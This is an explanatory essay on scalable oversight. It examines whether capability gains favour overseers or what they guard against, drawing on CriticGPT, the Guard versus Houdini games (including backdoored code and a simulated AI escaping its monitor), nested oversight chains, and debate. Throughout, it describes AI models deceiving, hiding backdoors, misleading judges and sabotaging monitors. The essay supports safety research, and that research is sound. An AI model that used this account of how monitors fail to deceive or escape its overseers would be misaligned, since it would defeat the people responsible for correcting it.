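# Safety proposals that assume AI capability gains reach only the trusted side

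## The assumption and how to check a proposal for it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. Much of the field now relies on AI to do this work. AI systems grade other AI systems' answers, monitor them while they operate, attack them to expose weaknesses, and patch software before attackers find the vulnerabilities. People are slower and more expensive, and on some tasks they can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker overseers could supervise more capable AI systems.

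These methods improve as AI improves, which is much of their appeal. But AI also becomes more capable as the system under review, as an attacker's tool, and as an assistant in the laboratory that builds the next model. A proposal of this kind works only if each advance helps the overseers more than it helps whatever they guard against. Sometimes there are good reasons to expect that, but often nobody has written them down.

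### A reviewer and a writer from the same model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid trainers compare a model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. If the trainers miss an error, the training may reward it. This is a concern because, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become "more subtle" as it becomes more accurate. OpenAI responded with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on errors in code. People who reviewed code with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

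The critic and the model it reviews are closely related. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), every version of CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one neural network. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that reviews changes to OpenAI's own code, with access to the whole repository and the ability to run programs. This reviewer is the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code under review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues expect the "raw intelligence" of writer and reviewer to rise in parallel. An advance that yields a sharper reviewer therefore also yields a better writer, whose remaining bugs are likely to be harder to find. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz added that the writer might slip past the reviewer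 by default because both roles belong to one model.

Trębacz and colleagues concede that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the reviewer keeps its advantage, so they offer a proxy. When the reviewer comments on a change that Codex wrote by itself, the author edits the code in response 46% of the time, compared with 53% for changes that people wrote. They take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective. The proxy is weak because it covers only the comments the reviewer made, not the bugs it missed, and because it comes from one point in time, while the worry is about a trend. Less reassuringly, the same post reports that when the reviewer was given less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on code the model had written than on code people had written.

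### Two sides and four assumptions

The trusted side is the people who oversee, test or defend, together with the AI systems that work for them. The other side is whatever the proposal guards against. In code review that is the model being overseen, and in computer security it is outside attackers. Attackers get similar tools once a comparable model goes on sale or someone publishes one with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

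In proposals to speed up safety research with AI, the other side is capability research, which builds the next, stronger model. The danger is that AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, which can happen even if nobody involved is hostile. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) offers a relevant measure called the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight an AI development process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Better monitoring tools make more oversight possible, but the automated process may need more oversight than the old one did, and a company with good tools may still skip checks to save time or money.

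Uplift is how much better someone does at a task because a more capable AI is available. A proposal can survive uplift on the other side only by leaning on some assumption about who gets the gain and what they do with it. There are four:

- The access assumption is that only the trusted side has the new capability. A company might keep its best bug-finding model to itself and count on no attacker having anything as good.
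- The conversion assumption is that both sides have the capability but it helps the trusted side more. A smarter model might improve faster at spotting bugs than at writing bugs that escape notice.
- The timing assumption is that the trusted side gets the capability first and has time to use it. Software maintainers might get a model three months before everyone else and patch their programs in those months, an instance of what philosophers call differential technological development.
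- The loyalty assumption is that the capable AI on the trusted side really works for that side, and works correctly. A code reviewer must report the flaws it finds even when a copy of itself wrote the code.

Almost every proposal needs loyalty and at least one of the other three. OpenAI's code reviewer is the same model as the code writer, so it doesn't have exclusive access. It has no head start either, because an upgrade to that model reaches both roles. The proposal therefore depends entirely on conversion and loyalty.

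### What a shared gain does to the odds

The Elo rating system, which comes from chess, helps to show how much turns on these assumptions. It gives every player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, carried it over to oversight. They set language models against each other in games where one player tries to thwart oversight and the other tries to prevent that, and they gave each model two separate ratings, one for each role. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

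$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

Suppose the overseer is rated 1000 and the opponent 1200. Then (H − G)/400 is 0.5, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, and p is 1/4.16, or 24%. Now suppose a new generation of models adds 300 points of general ability for anyone who has it.

| Who gains, and how much | G | H | Overseer wins |
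|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1000 | 1200 | 24% |
| Both sides, in full | 1300 | 1500 | 24% |
| Only the overseer | 1300 | 1200 | 64% |
| Both, but the opponent turns only half of it into skill at this task | 1300 | 1350 | 43% |
| Both, but the overseer turns only half of it into skill at this task | 1150 | 1500 | 12% |

The figure is 64% under the access assumption, and also under the timing assumption for as long as the head start lasts. Once the opponent has the new model too, the figure drops back to 24%, and the overseer keeps only what it managed to do during the head start. The 43% and 12% figures come from the same pair of models with the same gain in general ability, so the difference between them is due entirely to conversion.

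Suppose both sides gain Δ points of general ability, and the overseer turns a fraction a of that gain into task skill while the opponent turns a fraction b. The opponent's lead, H − G, then changes by (b − a)Δ. These changes add up, so over several generations the rates matter more than the starting position. After a second gain of 300 points, the overseer with the favourable rate is at 64% and the one with the unfavourable rate is at 5%.

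The rates at which general ability converts into task skill can also change. Engels and colleagues model task skill as flat until a player has some minimum of general ability, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once more intelligence no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. If an overseer has reached its ceiling and its opponent has not, an advance in general ability that reaches both sides improves only the opponent's skill. A conversion rate measured on this year's models is therefore weak evidence about the models of two years from now. The slopes they measured favour the overseer in some games and the opponent in others.

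The formula omits two things. First, it describes a single contest, while an attacker may have many attempts and need only one success. An overseer who wins 64% of the time has about a 1% chance of winning ten independent contests in a row. Second, the formula doesn't account for loyalty, because it assumes that each player tries to win. An AI reviewer that approves the work of its own copies without proper scrutiny performs far below its rating.

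### Why equal gains need not cancel

The second row of the table, where everyone gets better and nothing changes, holds only if the two conversion rates are equal. There are arguments for either rate being higher.

The classic argument for optimism is that checking work is easier than doing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of a version of this argument. The researchers trained five models of increasing capability both to write summaries and to criticise them, and asked people to judge the results. People found flaws in the strongest models' summaries about 20% less often than in the weakest model's. But the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise. Both roles therefore benefited from the capability gains, with the overseer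 benefiting more. The researchers had "no strong reason" to think this trend fundamental. The picture was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and they did not know whether the trend would survive if reinforcement learning trained both writer and critic. They also found that models could often recognise a poor answer without being able to explain the flaw to a person, and this shortfall showed no clear sign of shrinking in larger models.

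*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, contrary to the old intuition, coding agents now make it easier to generate complicated candidate solutions than to verify them reliably. It concludes that no fixed scoring method stays effective as the scored model improves, so verification "must co-evolve with the generator". If that is right, an overseer that keeps last year's checks falls behind even when its own model gets the same upgrade as the model it oversees.

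Training on human approval may also make the other side more persuasive without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that one experiment, on questions about long stories, cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. Without the answer, a model can learn little except how to sound convincing. When they restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They reran only one of the original settings, without the human judges. They still accept that the incentive to mislead is real, but the size of the effect is unknown.

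How well an overseer performs depends a good deal on the evidence and tools it has. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI reviewers to accept or reject code patches written by stronger agents. The reviewers' size did not consistently predict their quality. Given an organised account of the patch but no independent check of it, a reviewer with 235 billion parameters rejected only 28% of the defective patches, while one with 8 billion rejected 70%. Size is only a rough measure of ability, though, and these models came from different families. Reviewers did better with evidence that could settle the disputed point, such as a test that fails when the required behaviour is missing. A conversion rate therefore depends partly on the task and the tools available, and better tools can raise it even when a better model does not.

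When a person makes the final decision, some of the gain in AI capability is lost, so a stronger assistant does not automatically make that person a better reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), an AI and a pool of human raters checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence the AI had gathered. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to trust it too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help did harm.

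For outside attackers, the debate has centred on whether attack and defence require the same abilities. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an AI able to protect humanity indefinitely from hostile AI must have, broadly, every capability that the hostile AI has. Its examples are security services, whose officers must be able to shoot as terrorists do, and computer security, where attackers and defenders understand the same machines. The post gives three reasons for the symmetry: attack and defence need the same model of how the world works, both have to search for weak points, and a lopsided conflict often contains even contests, as when one squad of an occupying army meets one squad of guerrillas. The post offers the thesis tentatively and allows that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each capability than the attacker.

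The thesis is about kinds of ability, so it leaves the conversion rates open, but it does affect access and loyalty. If defence needs an AI that could carry out the attack, nobody can make the world safe by building only harmless models, and a defender's model becomes an attacker's model if someone steals it or it turns out to be disloyal.

The best counterargument, which the post itself makes, is that a shared gain in AI ability could heavily favour the defender where formal verification is practical. An attacker has to show only that one weakness exists, while a defender has to show that none does, but the defender need not go through the weaknesses one at a time. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, and one such proof can rule out a whole class of attacks without the defender knowing any of them. Writing these proofs is a different skill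 from breaking in, and the attacker has no equivalent method.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a related question, how well people can do if both sides have comparable AI. He assumes that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. The name comes from a proof about board games, in which the first player can always use any strategy that would have won for the second. Under this assumption, equal uplift is fairly harmless, because people who start with most of the world's resources can copy what works and keep their share.

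Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy, and so unable to copy it. An AI that defers to its users' mistakes will then lose to one that doesn't. Christiano answered that users need not pick the strategy themselves. They can ask for something as broad as flexible influence that they can later use as they wish, and leave the means to the AI. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, but users who cannot follow the strategy depend on the AI to choose it well and to leave them in control. The argument therefore supports its conversion assumption by relying on a larger loyalty assumption. Wei Dai also thought "assumption" was the wrong word, since it makes more sense to work on making the claim true. Christiano agreed that this research goal could use a better name.

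### Stated, tested, violated

Authors state an assumption when they write it in a form that evidence could contradict. For example, Trębacz and colleagues say that writer and reviewer will improve in parallel, and say they are watching whether a real advantage in checking persists. A general remark that AI will help with oversight does not count, because no result could contradict it.

To test an assumption, researchers have to run an experiment that could show it to be false. For the conversion assumption, they have to give the new capability to both sides and measure again, at two or more levels of ability. Saunders and colleagues did this with five models, though they tested on summaries and used models that had not been trained to hide their flaws. Testing a timing assumption requires other evidence, such as how long the head start lasts and how much the defenders get done during it.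 Testing a loyalty assumption requires experiments in which the trusted side's AI has a reason to fail the people it works for, or a fault that makes it do so.

A proposal violates an assumption it relies on when its own set-up contradicts that assumption. For example, a proposal may assume that only the trusted side has access to capability gains, yet use the same model as both the monitor and the system being monitored. This violates the assumption, whatever the detection rate. The proposal may still work for some other reason, which the paper should explain.

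The assumption is harder to notice when it is built into an experiment. If researchers give the trusted side the stronger model and the other side the weaker one, a high success rate shows what happens when the trusted side is already ahead, but not that it will be ahead. The same thing can happen when the opponent is a person. Much of the evidence for CriticGPT comes from bugs that contractors planted by hand. McAleese and colleagues made these bugs hard to find by asking the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, and they updated that critic twice. But the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, do not become more skilful saboteurs when the next model arrives. The study also used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, but nothing was trying to conceal those.

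*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on manipulation, comes much closer to a fair test. In it, 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, while talking with an AI. In half the conversations the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and without protection it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything. With the warden, the adversary's success rate fell to 30.4%, although the warden was the weaker model. When the AI was honest, the warden's false alarms reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In 16,212 simulated conversations, wardens cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. The main simulated experiments never gave the trusted side a stronger model than the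 adversary.

The result counts against the bluntest conclusion of the symmetry thesis, that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI, at least for persuasion over about ten turns of chat. But the experiment did not test whether a warden would be loyal. The researchers could assume it was, because they gave it its instructions and it had no goal of its own in the conversation. The experiment shows that a weaker warden helps across a given capability gap (the difference in general ability between the two sides). It does not show what happens when warden and adversary both move up a generation, because the simulated adversary always came from the top of its model family.

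An experiment can also give reviewers an advantage other than a stronger model. Guo and colleagues gave their reviewers the results of the official hidden tests for each patch, which no reviewer would have in ordinary use. Five of the six then caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound. They then reran the experiment without the official tests, using only automatic code checks and newly generated tests. On 121 patches from the same coding agent, that system caught 76% of the defective ones and rejected 66% of the good ones.

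## Chains of weaker models that oversee stronger ones

The warden experiment suggests that a weaker AI can help oversee a somewhat stronger one. Developers of very capable systems will need oversight across much wider capability gaps, and a common plan is to work in stages. They use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they trust the stronger model to oversee one that is stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Google DeepMind researchers call it bootstrapping in a 2025 safety plan.

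The plan depends on the conversion assumption because skill at overseeing has to keep up with skill at evading oversight at each stage. It also depends repeatedly on the loyalty assumption, because each overseen model later becomes an overseer. Engels and colleagues measured conversion in four games and used the results to estimate how often a whole chain would succeed.

### Two ratings for every model

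The researchers call the overseer in their games the Guard and the model that tries to defeat oversight the Houdini, after the escape artist. They had fourteen language models play both roles and calculated each model's Elo rating in each role from the share of games that each Guard won against each Houdini.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 1103, and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o, scored 1377. These ratings partly reflect what people like to read, and Engels and colleagues accept that the scores measure intelligence imperfectly.

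The conversion rate is the slope, α, of the curve that relates a model's general score, g, to its rating in one role, E. Written out, the curve with its two plateaus is:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model below g₁ is too weak to play the game properly, and a model above g₂ already plays as well as the game allows.

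Engels and colleagues tested for this shape in a game with a known solution. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus with a rise in between, although some weaker models deviated from the curve. For the oversight games, the researchers added a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

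### The four games

In the game Mafia, one player is secretly a Mafia member and eliminates a villager each night. Everyone talks during the day and votes on whom to throw out. The Guard plays the five villagers, and the Houdini plays the Mafia member. Both roles' ratings rose with general ability, and the Guard's rose faster.

In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, tries to pick the correct answer. The judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' result because debate is adversarial. A more persuasive model argues better for the false answer, but its equally strong opponent also argues better for the true one. The result is therefore only weak evidence that stronger models are no better at misleading a judge when no equally strong model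 argues back. The pattern appeared on three of the four question sets, each with only 20 questions. On the fourth, neither side improved much.

Backdoor Code is the exception, because the Houdinis' ratings climbed steeply while the Guards' hardly moved. In this game, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a working Python program. It wins if the program still passes its ordinary tests, fails on one input that the Houdini has chosen, and gets past the Guard's inspection. Despite their gains, even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards.

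This result is less alarming given its cause, although it looks like the worst one for oversight. Stronger Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. The steep slope therefore comes from coding ability, and gains from that source end once a model can nearly always write a working backdoor. The Guard also had an easier job than a real code reviewer. It lost only when it approved bad code, so a Guard that flagged every program would never have lost.

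Wargames is a role-playing exercise set in a fictional AI company. The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. For five simulated months, each side submits plans and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the events. It then decides whether the AI escaped. The Guard's rating rose clearly as models got stronger. Engels and colleagues describe the Houdini's rating as mostly constant in the paper, but as rising slowly and noisily in a blog post about the work. They suspect that stronger Houdinis won no more often because all the models tried similar strategies. The choice of narrator may also have limited the results, since a plan too subtle for Gemini 2.0 Flash to follow would not have helped the Houdini win.

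The Guard's skill rose faster in three of the four games. In all four, the models deceived because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues wanted to train models to behave adversarially over time, but many of the models were proprietary, so they could not retrain them. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and none of the fourteen models was a reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

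### Evidence from other models and games

The lack of reasoning models matters because these were the models that improved at deception in *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). The paper used a game much like Mafia, in which crewmates do jobs around a map while hidden impostors kill them, and everyone meets to vote out suspects. Eighteen models played 2,054 games and received separate ratings as impostors and as crewmates. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the rest, but only about as good as smaller and older models when playing as crewmates. If the same is true of oversight, training models to reason helps the Houdini and does little for the Guard, the reverse of the Mafia result.

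But an impostor can win without deceiving anyone. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tried to measure deception separately from winning in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, with newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before and after each meeting, players estimated the probability that each of the others was an impostor. Deception counted as successful if crewmates suspected the impostor less after the discussion than before. Crewmates' ratings, which were based on wins, had a correlation of 0.81 with their accuracy at spotting impostors. For impostors, the correlation between rating and successful deception was only 0.22. When models played against copies of themselves, discussion increased suspicion of the impostor on average for every model. Among open-weight models, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception.

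*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports a compatible result from 1,100 games. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and this rarely helped them win. The high impostor ratings that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found may therefore come more from survival or well-timed kills than from lying.

Their result is still relevant, because losing to good timing is also a failure of oversight. Mirakhor's version of the game also limited how much skill at lying could help, since the simulator gave each impostor an alibi and a choice of three prepared lies, and flagged to other players any statement that contradicted the record of who had been where. Whether the Guard's advantage in Mafia would hold with current models is an open question.

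A Guard's skill can also fail to rise at all as its general capability increases. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors. They had to detect a signal that, at its strongest, was a simple mismatch between types of item. They averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for a 20-line program. More capable models showed no detectable advantage, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. The same models scored close to 100% once they were told what to compare. They could make the comparison but did not make it without being told to, so a more capable Guard might not have helped.

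### How a chain multiplies its risks

Suppose the first trusted model is D points of general ability below the model that people eventually want to oversee. They divide the gap into n equal steps. The trusted model oversees a model D/n points above it, that model oversees the next, and so on until the last Guard faces the target. Call the starting model number 0 and the target number n. Model j has a Guard rating G_j, and the model above it has a Houdini rating H_{j+1}. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

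$$P(n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_{j+1} - G_j)/400}}$$

More steps make each contest less lopsided but also add contests that the Guards have to win. Which effect is larger depends on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of the same general ability.

Take the case where both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. Let A be the number of rating points by which a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability. Each Houdini is then D/n − A points ahead of its Guard, and the formula becomes

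$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If the gap D is 400 points and the Guard has no built-in advantage (A = 0), a single step pits the Guard against a Houdini 400 points ahead, and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. With two steps, each Houdini is 200 points ahead and the Guard wins each contest 24% of the time, but it has to win both, and 0.24 × 0.24 is about 6%. Further steps lower the chance again, so one step is best. A Guard without an advantage wins less than half of its contests however small the steps are, and the chain works only if the Guard wins them all.

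If the Guard is 400 points better at equal general ability, A is 400. The Guard then wins a single step 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps.

| Steps across a 400-point gap | Guard has no built-in advantage | Guard is 400 points better at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
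| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

The second column of results peaks and then falls because even a Guard with this advantage loses to an equally intelligent Houdini about 9% of the time. With ten steps, the chance of success falls to 31%. Wider gaps also lower it. For a gap of 800 points, the best chain has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time, and for 1,200 points, the best has six steps and succeeds 19% of the time.

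In the paper, a larger gap in general ability can, counterintuitively, make oversight easier, but only if the target's lead in the game itself stays the same. A Houdini then needs more general intelligence to reach the same skill at escaping, which gives the Guard a larger built-in advantage. The result doesn't mean that a stronger model is easier to oversee when the rules of the game stay the same.

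### Why favourable slopes were not enough

Engels and colleagues applied the formula to the lines they had fitted for each game, choosing the number of steps that gave the best result. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The slopes favour the Guard in three of these games, but the chain's estimated failure rate is still above 85% in two of those three.

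This is partly because the first Guard gets no benefit from its own slope. It is the model people already trust, and its skill is fixed, while the Houdini it faces has already gained from being more intelligent. The Guard's slope matters only in longer chains, where intermediate models serve as stronger Guards, and each of those models adds a contest in which oversight can fail.

Suppose that Guard and Houdini start level, and that the Guard's slope is 1 while the Houdini's is 0.5. This version of the conversion assumption is generous, because general ability helps the overseer twice as much. Across a 400-point gap, a single step succeeds 24% of the time. With two steps, the first Guard wins 36% of the time and the second, which is evenly matched, wins 50%, so the chain succeeds 18% of the time. Better conversion improves the odds in the second contest, but the Guard is still more likely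 to lose the first. The Guard needs a substantial lead at the start as well as a better slope, and Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight methods that provide both.

Debate's success rate is higher mainly because the judge has only two answers to choose from. A judge who picks at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Because the debaters' ratings stay flat, a wider gap doesn't lower the judge's success rate much below 50%. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance, so it would be misleading to treat oversight there as nearly four times as successful as in Mafia.

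In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. Guards start with the higher rating, so extra steps help at first, but the Houdini's rating rises faster and eventually overtakes theirs, and one step becomes best again. Engels and colleagues report in their blog post that success drops to about zero once the gap passes roughly 1,000 points. Debate is the exception in the paper, where its success rate levels off near 50%.

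These percentages are rough. The fourteen models span only 274 Arena points, so a gap of 400 is wider than the whole range tested. The estimates extend straight lines beyond that range and assume that neither side's skill plateaus. The results would be worse if the Guard's skill levelled off first and better if the Houdini's did.

Still, the estimates fall so far short of acceptable safety that modest errors would not change the conclusion for these four games. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that US rules require the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 per year. They add that a developer might have to repeat the whole process regularly. If each chain had a 1% chance of a failure that permanently ended human control, the chance that humans were still in control would fall below half after 69 chains.

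### Trust passed up the chain

Engels and colleagues calculated all these estimates by multiplying the results of separate games. They did not run a chain in which one model oversees another and the second then becomes the Guard. A Guard that wins at Mafia has exposed an opponent but has not made it loyal. Before the chain can continue, somebody has to turn that model into a faithful overseer, and the calculation assumes this has happened whenever the Guard wins. The experiments do not test this loyalty assumption.

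Even in simple settings, a problem can be detected without being fixed. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the work of Engels and colleagues, simulated the sale of a used car with a failing transmission. The seller was a language model told to hide the fault. A small monitor model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer, also a language model, when it found concealment. Buyers with a monitor walked away more often. But weaker buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted exploitative deals anyway. By the standard of the four games, the monitor would have succeeded even in those cases.

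The formula also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that "could compound or attenuate errors". Some kinds of dependence would help. For example, each step in the two-step chain with a 58% success rate succeeds 76% of the time. If both steps always succeeded or failed together, the whole chain would also succeed 76% of the time.

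Dependence between the two models within a step is more worrying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, proposed a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), earlier research, including Goel and Strüber's paper, found that this overlap grows as models become more capable. Suppose an overseer and the model it checks are each wrong on 20% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of claims, and the overseer approves those mistakes. If they make exactly the same errors, the overseer approves mistakes on all 20%.

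Choosing overseers from a different model family reduced the correlation in that research but did not remove the blind spot. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answers cut the share of false claims that went undetected from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from greater accuracy, and the errors remained at least as correlated as before. Elo ratings can't capture this correlation, because they predict the same chance of success for a Guard against a close relative as against an unrelated model with the same Houdini rating. Neighbouring models in a real chain might well come from one developer and share much of their training.

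Loyalty could also erode gradually, without any single step that looks like a failure. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a chain in which each model trains its successor. The researchers trained a safe model on its own safe answers, with a harmless cue added, then used the result as the teacher for the next round. Over several rounds, models in both families tested became steadily more willing to go along with harmful requests. No one oversaw these models as a Guard would, and willingness to answer harmful requests differs from disloyalty to an overseer. But a chain that records only wins and losses could miss a similar decline, and the next Guard would then be less reliable than its rating implies.

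The trusted side's tools can have the same weakness. An appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers what happens if AI systems help write the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI. A disloyal model could then attack the oversight system, so people can no longer count it as an independent safeguard. In a nested chain, a bad model that got through one step might sabotage later steps even if it never served as a Guard.

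One response is to check every new overseer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends this whenever a revised system selects its own successors, and lists long sequences of such revisions as an open problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and argues that certifying each stage as safe never certifies the whole chain. It bases this on a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every self-modifying system of a certain kind, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. The proof rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open whether people could verify a particular model or accept a small, well-measured risk.

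*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for weaker models to oversee a stronger agent while it works. It uses conformal techniques, which set a threshold from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Such guarantees normally depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Each promotion in a nested chain brings in a different Guard and a stronger Houdini, so the developer would need fresh cases every time, and someone reliable enough to identify the errors among them.

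## Debate and AI critics before a weaker judge

Debate gives the overseer help from a model as strong as the one under review, whereas each overseer in a nested chain has to catch a stronger model by itself. Two equally capable AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and each earns a reward when the judge takes its side.

Debate rests on a conversion assumption, that extra ability helps a debater defend a true claim more than it helps defend a false one. It needs no access or timing assumption, because any advance in AI reaches both debaters at once, though it may not reach the judge. Neither debater has to be loyal, because each has a reason to expose the other's lies. This works only while one side's win is the other's loss, because if both could be rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on the same lie.

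### The game and its theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. After a fixed number of turns, a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. A developer would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, the developer could use the model's opening answers without holding the debates.

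One of their examples is about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or know how to solve it. The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle.

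The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question for each setting, but use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to show how much a weak judge could gain if the claim holds.

Suppose the judge is a procedure H that can do only a manageable amount of computation, meaning that its running time grows as some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q). If an AI offers evidence x, the judge can check it by computing H(q, x), and the answer is yes if some x passes the check. Now add an opponent who replies with y. Alice wins only if she has an x that survives every possible reply:

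$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\, H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns and perfect play, the game can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than the class a judge could settle alone or by checking one AI's evidence.

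Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says 170. The rules require her to say how many are in the first half. She correctly says 95, which commits her to 75 in the second half, where there are really 73. Bob picks the second half, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and whether that number is prime. For primes up to a billion, about thirty rounds would be enough.

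Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Part of that improvement came from having the judge compare two digits instead of ten. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit and won if the judge named any wrong one, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

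The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model for both meets this requirement. The judge must be skilled enough too. Irving and colleagues expect that above some level of judging skill, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they do not know whether people reach that level. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate that follows one line of argument may never reach the premise that the judge is wrong about.

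### Errors that neither debater can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and some lies take little computation to construct but an extremely large amount to refute.

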